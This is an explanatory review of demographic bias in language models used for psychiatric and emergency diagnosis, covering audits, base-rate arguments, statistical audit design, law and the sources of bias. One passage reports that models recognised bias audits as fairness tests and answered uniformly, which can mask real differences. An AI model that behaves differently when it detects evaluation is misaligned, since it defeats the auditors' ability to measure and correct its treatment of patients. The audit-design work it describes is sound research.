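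Keough compared the depression scores, which run from 0 to 24, with those of adults in a national health survey. The survey used the same questionnaire rather than a diagnostic interview, so it measured symptoms. The models overstated depression by 2.8 to 5.5 points in every group with a valid comparison. About 18% of the simulated people reached the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Yet individual cases looked plausible, since 97.3% of the responses above the threshold included substantial low mood or loss of interest, at least one of which the DSM requires for a diagnosis of depression.

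The models' racial gaps were also different from the real ones:

| | Black minus White | Asian minus White |
|---|---|---|
| Real adults | +0.33 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.21 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.22 | −0.40 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.39 | −1.45 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.56 | −1.74 |

These gaps are tiny on a 24-point scale and would hardly matter to one patient, but they would matter to a researcher who used simulated patients to study racial disparities. On average, the models removed the difference between Black and White people, so the researcher might conclude that no disparity existed. The models also exaggerated the income gap. Low-income adults really score about 2 points higher than high-income adults, but in the simulation they scored 4.75 points higher.

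The models were describing typical members of a group, which is a different task from diagnosing a patient whose symptoms are given. A model could get these population gaps wrong and still diagnose individual patients fairly.

### What happened to the patient

Some medical decisions can be compared with a later outcome that doesn't depend on a clinician's opinion. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an emergency triage audit by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that used such outcomes. The researchers used records from two academic hospitals, in California and Massachusetts, to pair patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open models which patient should have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three chose the right patient much more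 often than chance.

The researchers then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate. They counted a harmful change if the model now chose the other patient. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the audit included 221,556 comparisons and 18 kinds of detail. The highest rate of harmful changes for any model and hospital was 9.5% when the detail was a history of psychiatric emergencies and 9.4% when it was a history of frequent visits. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

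This is more informative than a flip rate because the researchers knew which patient needed help. The results for race also make it unlikely that just any extra text would have had the same effect as a psychiatric history.

Stigmatizing wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired phrases differed in their facts as well as their tone. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today differs medically from one in stable treatment, so the models may have been responding partly to the facts.

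An auditor who knows the outcomes can also compare the kinds of errors a model makes in each group. Keough gives the example of COMPAS, software that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Researchers had no access to the algorithm, but they compared its scores with what defendants later did. They found that the software disproportionately misclassified Black defendants as high risk and White defendants as low risk.

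Some apparent outcomes are clinicians' decisions. In an earlier triage audit, Young and Matthews compared models' urgency scores with whether the hospital had admitted the patient. According to OpenTrain AI, which quotes the audit's abstract, a DeepSeek model had a consistent gender bias but showed only a small gap (0.013) when the researchers checked its scores against admissions. Both results can be true if doctors admit women less readily than equally ill men, because a model that rates women as less urgent will then predict admissions well for both sexes.

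Psychiatric diagnosis has no close equivalent to deterioration in an emergency room. Researchers could follow patients for years to see whether they ever have psychotic symptoms while their mood is normal, but the original diagnosis affects their treatment, which affects what happens to them. For instance, antipsychotic drugs also treat mania, so a man with bipolar disorder whose doctors think he has schizophrenia may improve on these drugs, and his improvement would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

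### Whether a model should use base rates

A base rate is how common a disorder is in a group. If schizophrenia really is more common among Black Americans, an accurate model should arguably take the higher base rate into account.

Suppose a man hears voices and has had periods of mania, but nobody has recorded whether he also hears the voices when his mood is normal. Suppose too that if he is White, he is equally likely to have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so the odds of schizophrenia are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Now assume that the true odds are 1.77 times as high for Black patients, the ratio that Olbert and colleagues found in studies with structured interviews. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining base rates with evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. For a Black man with the same symptoms, the odds are therefore 1.77 to 1, a probability of 1.77/2.77, or 64%.

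The calculation assumes that 1.77 is the right ratio for schizophrenia relative to bipolar disorder, and that the symptoms are equally strong evidence in both groups. If bipolar disorder with psychosis were 1.5 times as common among Black patients, the ratio would drop to 1.18 and the probability to 54%.

The argument for using the base rate is that it makes estimates more accurate. If the 1.77 is correct, 64 of every 100 Black men with these symptoms have schizophrenia. A model's estimate of 50% would then be too low, and some of those men might go without the right treatment. Doctors routinely consider a patient's age and sex in this way.

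Base rates matter most in ambiguous cases. With an odds ratio of 1.77, a 95% probability for a White patient becomes only 97% for a Black patient. A model that used base rates correctly would therefore show almost no racial gap in clear cases and a larger one in ambiguous cases. A biased model might show the same pattern, but the size of the gap could help distinguish the two. Giving the White man a 50% chance of schizophrenia and the Black man a 90% chance, for example, would imply an odds ratio of 9, far above 1.77.

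The ratio of 1.77 may itself contain bias, since clinicians who used structured interviews in Cincinnati made the same mistakes as other clinicians. If bias accounted for half of it on the logarithmic scale, the true ratio would be 1.33 and the probability 57%. Using the household survey's odds ratio of 3.49 would give 78%, with a range from 58% to 90% because the survey's estimate is imprecise. A model learns from text about diagnoses that clinicians have already made rather than looking up these figures, so the base rate it learns could include their bias.

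Race may also stand in for living conditions, since adjusting for neighborhood vulnerability shrank the gap in the household survey. Neighborhood conditions may not explain the whole gap, but if deprivation causes some of it, a racial base rate will overestimate the risk for a Black man from a prosperous area and underestimate it for a White man from a poor one. A clinician or model could ask about a patient's circumstances instead of inferring them from race.

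A third objection applies even if the 1.77 is exactly right. The DSM's rule about excluding mood disorders applies whatever the patient's race, so the clinician should ask for any necessary information the record lacks. Suppose people with schizophrenia are nine times as likely as people with bipolar disorder to say they hear voices when their mood is normal. If the man says he does, the probability of schizophrenia rises to 90% if he is White and 94% if he is Black. His answer is much stronger evidence than his race, and it reduces the gap from 14 points to 4.

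Sometimes nobody can ask the missing question, and then the dispute over base rates remains. But a model that must name one diagnosis could do a lot of harm by using base rates. If it always chose the more likely disorder, it would diagnose schizophrenia in all 100 Black men with these symptoms, including the 36 who had bipolar disorder. Listing both disorders and the missing question would avoid this.

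Even an accurate base rate can lead to a bad decision about treatment. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. They sent young women to the emergency room far less often than men of the same age:

| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
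| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose the women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a buildup of pressure around the brain that is more common in women of childbearing age. They were more likely to consider a tumor or another mass in the men. The gap in referrals disappeared at age 65.

The models may have been right about which diagnosis was more likely. But if a mass were the cause in 10% of the men and 4% of the women, a doctor would still need to rule it out quickly in both groups, and the hypertension itself can damage sight. Wong recommends deciding how urgent a case is separately from estimating which diagnosis is most likely. The experiment used only one set of symptoms, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

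### Naming the result

Auditors can say that a model reproduced, reduced, reversed or exaggerated a human bias only if they have a measure of that bias on the same kind of case and in the same units. The table illustrates these four terms with an example in which clinicians diagnose schizophrenia ten percentage points more often in Black patients than in White patients with identical symptoms.

| Name | The model's gap compared with the clinicians' | Example of a plausible range for the model's gap |
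|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Same direction and about the same size | 8 to 12 points |
| Reduced | Clearly smaller, or close to zero | 1 to 4 points |
| Reversed | Clearly in the opposite direction | −8 to −3 points |
| Exaggerated | Same direction and clearly larger | 15 to 22 points |

A range of −5 to 20 points would not justify any of these names, so the auditor should call the result inconclusive. The auditor should also decide before the test how close counts as "about the same size".

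The same names can describe how a model changes a population disparity in its answers. In Keough's study, the models' average gap between Black and White people was −0.13 (range −0.27 to 0.01), compared with a real gap of 0.33. Together, the models reduced the disparity, but the range includes zero, so the result is too uncertain to say that they reversed it. We can't yet apply any of the four names to McCalla and colleagues' eating disorder results, because no clinicians judged the same cases.

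Researchers who use any of these names should also state what they are comparing the model with. If a model diagnosed schizophrenia in 25 of the 100 group A patients in the invented clinic and made no errors in group B, its bias would be half the clinicians'. Judged against the blinded experts' diagnoses, it would still have misdiagnosed five people.

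## How would a reliable audit be built?

To test whether a language model overdiagnoses schizophrenia in Black patients, an auditor could take cases of other illnesses that resemble schizophrenia, make counterfactual pairs that differ only in the patient's race, and count how often the diagnosis changes in each direction. This would need no new methods, but recent research has found several ways an audit can reach the wrong answer.

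### Cases that could reveal the error

The main set could be 200 patients with hallucinations or delusions whom blinded experts have diagnosed with bipolar disorder or severe depression. By that standard, every schizophrenia diagnosis the model gives them is an error. The auditor also needs a second set of patients whom the experts diagnosed with schizophrenia. Otherwise, a model that never diagnosed schizophrenia in Black patients would look best.

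The audit needs cases about different patients rather than one description reworded many times. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a November 2026 audit by Young and Matthews, explains why its six pain cases were too few. Even if a model favored the same group in all six, the p-value would be about 0.03, because six coin tosses come up all heads or all tails 2 times in 64. Correcting for seven comparisons can require a p-value of about 0.007, which takes at least nine cases even if they all agree.

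Each case should have a clear and an ambiguous version. McCalla and colleagues made their ambiguous eating disorder cases by weakening the diagnostic signs, adding hints of other disorders, altering the timeline, blurring the severity and leaving out information. With so many changes at once, it is hard to know which change made the model uncertain. For schizophrenia, the auditor could change only the timing. In the clear version, the patient would hear voices only during manic periods, and the ambiguous version would leave out when he hears them. A wrong diagnosis of the ambiguous version is more forgivable, but errors should still be equally common for Black and White patients.

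Before running anything, the auditor should have a program confirm that the two texts in each pair differ only in the words that convey identity. Two recent studies reported making mistakes of this kind. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge job applications, loan applications and emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the job applications, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the subset had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while those with White names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

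The other mistake was in a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues. After a refusal, they sent the reference patient's prescribing prompt again, adding an explanation that the cases were invented. The other patients' prompts lacked this explanation, so the researchers could not attribute any difference in prescribing to the patients' identities.

### Labels, names and other cues

The audit could combine four racial groups with two sexes to make eight identities, and compare the White man with each of the other seven. The most important comparison is between Black men and White men, because the evidence of misdiagnosis by clinicians is strongest there. The auditor should publicly name this as the main comparison before collecting any answers.

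Some prompts should state the patient's identity and others should imply it with a name, using several names for each group, because the choice of cue can change the conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two racial cues gave clearly opposite results, one favoring Black users and the other White users. The result from a single cue differed in direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. However, the majority is not necessarily right, and many of the differences were small.

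Adding more lists of names doesn't solve this problem. In one study, three lists with few names in common changed the models' answers in almost exactly the same way (a correlation of about 0.99). The effects of dialect correlated much less with those of the other cues (about 0.49). An auditor should therefore report the result for each type of cue, not only an average.

Asking the model to guess the patient's race in a separate conversation also helps, since models miss many of these cues. In most of the nine combinations, the guessed race predicted the model's answers, and where it did, it had a larger effect than the race the researchers meant to convey.

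Finally, some versions should add an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. If "plays chess" changes the diagnosis as often as "Black" does, the model may simply be sensitive to any extra words.

### How to ask for the diagnosis

The auditor should ask for the diagnosis in two ways. A forced answer names one disorder, which makes it easy to count but can exaggerate a slight preference, as with the eating disorder cases. An open answer would list the possible diagnoses, how likely each one is, and any questions to ask the patient next. If both versions of the patient get the same list but only the answer for the White man includes a question about his mood, the forced answer would miss an important difference.

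Other research suggests that the format can matter a great deal. In a study of charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when they rated applications one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran later looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care and did not find it. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

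One study found that the first person in a list ranked 0.11 places higher on average. In standardized units, this effect was about twice as large as the largest effect of race or sex (0.094 against 0.049), though the difference could be due to chance. The effect came from position within a list, although Young and Matthews cite the study as evidence that rating and ranking can have effects as large as those of race. An auditor who gives the model a list of disorders should therefore shuffle it every time.

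Models may also recognize that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under names from different racial groups, the models always ranked them as equal. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they gave the same answers just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the equal rankings were not evidence that the models treat racial groups equally.

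When the models answered in their own words, they never described an application shown on its own as a fairness test. They often did when they chose from a list of possible purposes, but that method was unreliable, because they also identified 74% of one set of comparisons as fairness tests even though the set contained no racial contrast. The safest approach for a psychiatric audit is to show the model only one version of one patient in each conversation.

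### Treatment and wording

A model could give both patients the right diagnosis and still recommend worse treatment for one of them. The auditor should list the important recommendations in advance, such as a mood stabilizer, a long-term antipsychotic, talking therapy or involuntary admission. Raters could then record whether the model makes each one for each patient. This is more informative than a general bias score.

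The same raters could check the wording, for example by recording whether an answer calls the patient dangerous, uncooperative or dishonest when nothing in the case supports it. They should see the answers with names and racial terms removed, and some of the answers they compare should come from identical prompts. If their scores differ as much between those answers as between answers about Black and White patients, the scores are not measuring bias.

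Every item needs a definition. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave their model no criteria for caution with controlled substances, so its answers on that decision may have varied because the question was vague. An audit that asked "Is this patient dangerous?" without defining "dangerous" would have the same problem.

### Repeated runs

The auditor should run each version of each case several times to measure the noise floor, which is how often two runs of the same prompt give different answers. If a model diagnoses schizophrenia in 3 of 10 runs, the answers differ in 21 (3 × 7) of the 45 possible pairs of runs, so the noise floor for that case is 47%. The floor for the whole audit is the average across cases.

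Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the floor for both versions in a comparison, separately for each decision. They also recommend running the versions in random order and recording when each one runs. Companies sometimes update a model without announcing it, and if all the versions with White patients ran first, an update halfway through could look like racial bias. The audit should use the same settings the hospital will use.

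Their pilot shows how a single run can make ordinary variation between runs look like serious bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5 of 24.

A floor estimated from only a few cases is also unreliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated 13.6% from four cases, then 8.7% from sixteen. A lower floor means fewer pairs change by chance, so an audit needs more cases to collect the same number of changes. To expect 25 changed pairs from a model with no bias, an auditor would need 184 cases by the first estimate and 289 by the second.

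Extra runs can't replace extra cases. Running 20 cases ten times each gives 200 answers for each version, but if the model gives unusual answers to two of those cases, they will make up a tenth of the results however often the auditor repeats all 20.

### A worked example

Suppose blinded experts have diagnosed 200 patients with a mood disorder. A model reads two versions of each case, one describing a Black man and the other a White man, and must give one diagnosis for each. It diagnoses schizophrenia in 60 cases when the patient is Black and in 45 when he is White.

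| | Schizophrenia when White | Another diagnosis when White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schizophrenia when Black** | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| **Another diagnosis when Black** | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| **Total** | 45 | 155 | 200 |

The model gave the same kind of answer to both versions in 165 pairs (35 + 130), so the direction of a bias can be measured only from the 35 pairs where its answers differed. In 25 of those, only the Black version got a schizophrenia diagnosis, and in the other 10, only the White version did.

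These numbers are enough to calculate the main measures except the noise floor, which requires rerunning the identical prompts. Suppose the auditor did this and the answer changed in an average of 33 of the 200 cases.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired difference | (25 − 10) / 200 | 7.5 percentage points |
| Flip rate | (25 + 10) / 200 | 17.5% |
| Noise floor | 33 / 200 | 16.5% |
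| Paired odds ratio | 25 / 10 | 2.5 |
| Standard error of the paired difference | √(35 − 15²/200) / 200 | 2.9 percentage points |
| Minimum detectable difference | 2.8 × 2.9 | 8.1 percentage points |

The flip rate is only one point above the noise floor, so it gives almost no sign of bias, but the direction of the changes can still reveal it. If race makes no difference, a changed pair is equally likely to go either way. With 35 changed pairs, the number going in a given direction would then be between 12 and 23 about 96% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would have a probability of 0.017. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test, and Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that it is valid even with only one run of each version.

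The test can miss biases that cancel out. If the model overdiagnosed schizophrenia in Black men with mania and underdiagnosed it in Black men with depression, the changes might split evenly between more and fewer schizophrenia diagnoses. The auditor should also report the results for each disorder separately.

A p-value of 0.017 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the audit compared seven groups with White men. Even if the model had no bias, seven independent tests would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next smallest with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Here the smallest p-value is 0.017, which is above 0.007, so the audit has not established a bias against Black men.

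A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. With seven tests, a p-value of 0.017 would count as significant if two other groups also had p-values of 0.02 or less. If the auditor had publicly named Black men as the main comparison beforehand, they could reasonably test that comparison at 0.05 and treat the other six as exploratory. This would not be reasonable if they chose the comparison afterward because it had the smallest p-value.

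An audit's minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference it would have an 80% chance of detecting. At a significance threshold of 0.05, this is 2.8 times the standard error. The observed difference of 7.5 points is slightly below this minimum, so an audit of this size would often miss a bias that large. The auditor would need about 375 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it after correcting for seven groups.

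To show that a difference is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result does not prove that a model is fair. The auditor first sets the largest difference that would be unimportant, say five percentage points in either direction, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. For Black men, the interval runs from 2.7 to 12.3 points, so the test fails. Suppose that for White women compared with White men, 12 pairs changed one way and 10 the other. The difference would be one point, with an interval from −2.9 to 4.9, just inside the margin, so the test would pass.

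The auditor can also check the method by planting a bias in the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. They recovered a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a gap of zero, so their method could miss small biases.

### Clinicians on the same cases

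The paired odds ratio of 2.5 isn't directly comparable to the 2.42 that Olbert and colleagues found for schizophrenia diagnoses in the United States, because they compared the overall odds of diagnosis in different groups of people. The equivalent figure for the invented model is 60/140 divided by 45/155, or 1.48. Even that would not be a fair comparison, because the patients in their data did not all have mood disorders.

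For a fair comparison, the auditor has to give clinicians the same 200 cases. No clinician should see both versions of a patient, because that would reveal the purpose of the test. If each clinician read ten cases, 40 clinicians could cover both versions of every case once. Recruiting that many is realistic, because Boberg and colleagues persuaded more than a thousand doctors to diagnose written cases.

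Suppose the clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia only in the Black version of 54 cases and only in the White version of 27. Their paired odds ratio would be 2.0, versus 2.5 for the model, and their paired difference would be 13.5 percentage points ((54 − 27)/200), versus 7.5 for the model. The model would then seem more biased than the clinicians by the odds ratio but less biased by the difference.

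Clinicians often disagree for reasons unrelated to race, so having a different clinician read each version of a case adds changes in both directions. If the model's results included ten extra random changes each way, its counts of 25 and 10 would become 35 and 20. The odds ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.75, but the difference would still be 15 cases. The difference in percentage points is therefore the safer measure for comparing a model with a group of clinicians, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the results.

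In this example, neither measure shows whether the model or the clinicians are more biased. The model's odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from half to three times the clinicians'. Its difference could be anywhere from 16 points smaller than theirs to 4 points larger. An audit big enough to detect a bias in a model may still be too small to show whether clinicians have a larger one.

### Which audits get published

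Even if every audit were well designed, the published ones might exaggerate how common bias is. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024. Of these, 22 found bias, including 15 of 16 on gender and 10 of 11 on race or ethnicity. They warn that researchers publish negative results less often. They also included only peer-reviewed articles, which may have left out more of those results.

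Suppose 100 teams test an unbiased model on seven groups and don't correct for the number of comparisons. About 30 of them will find a significant difference by chance. If 80% of those teams publish, but only 20% of the other 70 do, 24 of the 38 published articles (63%) will wrongly report bias.

The count of 10 of 11 also seems too high, because the review's own table lists two of the 11 studies on race as finding no significant bias, one in the text GPT-3.5 wrote about patients and the other in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. Some of the 24 studies have little to do with diagnosis, such as those on recommendation letters and advice to students. Only eight met all the quality criteria that applied to them.

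The best remedy is for auditors to register their plans in advance and publish whatever they find. Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test before collecting data and published a null result. Young and Matthews also published mostly null results, although they had not registered their plans.

### Who could run it

The model's answers would probably be the cheapest part of the audit. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services, mostly from small or inexpensive models. Testing 200 cases with eight identities, two types of cue, clear and ambiguous versions and five runs would take 32,000 answers for each way of asking. Leading models, longer records and open answers would cost considerably more, but probably still less than blinded diagnoses by experts and readings by clinicians.

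A group of university hospitals would be well placed to build the audit, since they have patient records and psychiatrists. They could prepare one set of cases and keep it private so that developers don't train models on it. Other hospitals could then submit the model they plan to use, with its exact settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues worry that hospitals serving patients on Medicaid or with limited English are the least able to afford repeated testing. Sharing one set of cases would lower the cost, because each hospital would pay only for the model's answers.

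Developers could also run the audit, and they could more easily fix any problems they found. But they have an interest in a favorable result, so someone else should hold the cases and analyze the answers.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule that implements it (Federal Register, 2024) includes a section on "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare lists screening among the uses of these tools. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, which reproduces the government's announcement, organizations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI in patient care.

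The rule doesn't require any particular test, such as counterfactual pairs. It applies to organizations that provide or pay for care, so it probably doesn't cover someone at home who asks a general chatbot about hearing voices.

That duty seems to remain in force. A federal court has struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity, but the Department of Health and Human Services said in June that the core protections still apply (HHS, 2026). The Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the provisions struck down.

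A second change could matter more for racial bias. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which the Department of Health and Human Services will no longer use "disparate impact" to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal funds. A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one racial group more than others even though it doesn't mention race. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, but it is unclear how much the new rule affects Section 1557.

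Pairs of records that differ only in race can show whether a model treats patients differently by race. If it diagnoses schizophrenia more often because a record says "Black", that is different treatment rather than disparate impact, though a court might still ask whether the hospital intended it. The extra referrals for homeless patients in the emergency studies would be a disparate impact if a hospital's Black patients were more likely to be homeless than its other patients, but pairs that change only race would not reveal it.

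The European Union's AI Act has more specific requirements, but they apply mainly to developers. It classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. If a developer doesn't offer its general chatbot for medical use, the requirements usually wouldn't cover it, even if many people ask it for a diagnosis. The requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

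Legal duties have not always led to testing. Omar and colleagues cite a survey of AI decision support tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that none included an evaluation of fairness across patient groups.

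## How does the bias enter a model, and can it be removed?

A language model could pick up a diagnostic bias from published text, from clinicians' notes or from later training in which people rate its answers. Researchers have found signs of bias in each of these sources, but nobody has traced a biased psychiatric diagnosis to any of them. Several remedies have reduced racial differences in other tasks, though no one has shown that any of them stops a model from misdiagnosing schizophrenia.

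### Published text

Older language software represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. It learned the numbers from a large collection of text and gave similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, so "doctor" was close to "nurse" and far from "gravel". Researchers measure closeness on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

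Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, looked for psychiatric bias in Word2Vec, a widely used set of vectors based on about 100 billion words of Google News. They took labels for groups of people and found the psychiatric term closest to each one. These are some of the results:

| Label | Closest psychiatric term | Similarity |
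|---|---|---|
| African_american | Schizoaffective disorder | 0.18 |
| English | Schizoaffective disorder | 0.13 |
| Black | Bipolar disorder | 0.13 |
| Man | Bipolar disorder | 0.12 |
| White | Alcoholism | 0.11 |
| Woman | Alcoholism | 0.10 |

The first row resembles the disparity in American clinics. But "Black", which can refer to the same people, was closest to bipolar disorder, the illness that clinicians seem to overlook in Black men. And "English" was closest to schizoaffective disorder, though English people are not known for having it.

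If the vectors contained a stable link between race and schizophrenia, it should have appeared with both names for the group. All the scores in the table are close to zero, so small accidents in the text could determine which diagnosis comes first. "Black" is also a color and a surname, so its vector reflects more than race. Straw and Callison-Burch used an exploratory method that could not test for statistical significance. When they asked the software to complete "White is to depression as Black is to...", it returned "undergone electroshock therapy" with a score of 0.52, but "depressive illnesses" scored 0.51.

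This is weak evidence that software learns from news text to associate Black people with schizophrenia. It is even weaker evidence about current models, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it and so can distinguish a Black patient from black coffee.

A better way to study training text is to train the same kind of model on different texts. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues did this in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), using three model designs and three collections of text, one medical and two general. They trained each of the nine models on 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then had the models complete sentences about people of different ethnic groups and compared the tone with Wikipedia's. Models trained on the medical collection generally wrote more neutrally, while those trained on FineWeb, one of the general collections, tended to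 be more positive about every group.

The experiment shows that the choice of training text can change how a model writes about ethnic groups. But the medical collection was mostly scientific articles, which are neutral in tone about nearly everything. A neutral article can still report that schizophrenia is more common in Black patients without mentioning misdiagnosis, and a measure of tone would not detect what a model learned from it.

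### Clinical notes

Clinicians' notes could affect a model in two ways. A developer might train the model on them, or a hospital might give the model a patient's notes and ask for a diagnosis. In the second case, even a model with no bias of its own could repeat the bias of whoever wrote the notes.

*Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) examined the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients at a large medical center. Of these patients, 8,114 were diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder, and the rest with anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. The researchers had Mistral 7B, a small language model, label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view. On average, it labeled 28% of the sentences as negative in notes about patients with schizophrenia or a related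 disorder, and 22% in the other notes.

When the researchers left the share of negative sentences out of the analysis, Black patients were significantly more likely than White patients to have a schizophrenia diagnosis, with a reported odds ratio of 1.10. The racial difference was no longer significant when they included it. The share of negative sentences had a reported odds ratio of 1.34.

The results don't support the idea that negative language explains the racial gap. Black patients' notes were 24% negative on average, about the same as for all patients in the study. That difference is too small to account for much of the gap in diagnosis rates, which were 36% for Black patients and 21% for White patients. The second analysis also let the effect of race vary with how negative the note was. In such an analysis, the remaining figure for race normally describes only patients whose notes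 contain no negative sentences. The racial gap was larger among patients with more negative notes.

The odds ratios are probably mislabeled too. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 2.1 for Black patients compared with White patients, and the paper's statistics match an ordinary linear regression, which doesn't produce odds ratios. If so, the reported 1.10 represents a substantial gap of roughly ten percentage points.

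Negative language is not necessarily biased. "He shouts at people nobody else can see" is unflattering, but it may accurately describe psychosis. Valentine and colleagues think it less likely that the negative sentences simply describe symptoms accurately, because Mistral refused to label some of the most explicit ones, such as those about assault. But fewer than 1% of all sentences went unlabeled, so most descriptions of severe symptoms must have remained. Notes about patients with depression also tended to be more negative.

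The length of the notes may matter more than their tone. Notes on Black patients had slightly fewer negative sentences than average but were also the shortest, at 27.1 sentences compared with 30.1 for Asian patients. The researchers did not examine what the shorter notes left out, but if it was sentences about sleep, spending or mood, a model would lack information needed to recognize bipolar disorder.

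In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues show that the wording of a clinical note can change a model's decisions. They wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then made versions that expressed doubt, blamed the patient or used demeaning language. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the notes and chose among four treatment options.

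All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt worsened treatment the most, and patients with fibromyalgia were the most affected. The wording influenced decisions much more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did.

Some of the paired sentences differ in substance as well as tone. A careful doctor might respond differently to a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" than to one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", which is the neutral version. The scoring also treated more care as better care, although not every patient with a sore knee needs both a scan and a surgical consultation. Still, replacing "has" with "is insisting" adds no medical information, so the results are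 good evidence that bias can enter through the record. Huang and colleagues did not test psychiatric disorders, where notes that cast doubt on the patient could matter even more.

This route is a problem for audits based on counterfactual pairs. Changing "Black" to "White" in a real patient's note leaves the original clinician's doubts and omissions in both versions, so the model may misdiagnose the patient in both and still appear fair.

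### Later training

Training with human ratings can teach a model to avoid openly prejudiced statements without removing the associations behind them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models trained this way. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For instance, when a question gave too little information to say which of two people was at fault, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

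The researchers then gave the models lists of words and told them to write one of two group labels after each word. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight negative words, such as "painful". To score each answer, they added the share of words in each set that matched the stereotype and subtracted 1. This answer scored 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the maximum, while an even split would have scored 4/8 + 4/8 − 1 = 0. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared.

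These associations also predicted decisions, such as whether GPT-4 would suggest a Black or a White candidate for a higher-status job. Each one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 wrote its word list and then made the decision within a single prompt, so the list may have influenced the decision. It was also less biased when it considered one person at a time, as a diagnostic tool normally would.

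*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to medicine and tested ten models. Associations were strongest for race, with an average score of 0.61. GPT-4o almost always paired African American patients with words like "non-compliant" and White patients with words like "compliant". If this association affected a model's diagnosis, the model might treat a Black patient's account as less reliable, as the interviewers in Eack and colleagues' study seem to have done.

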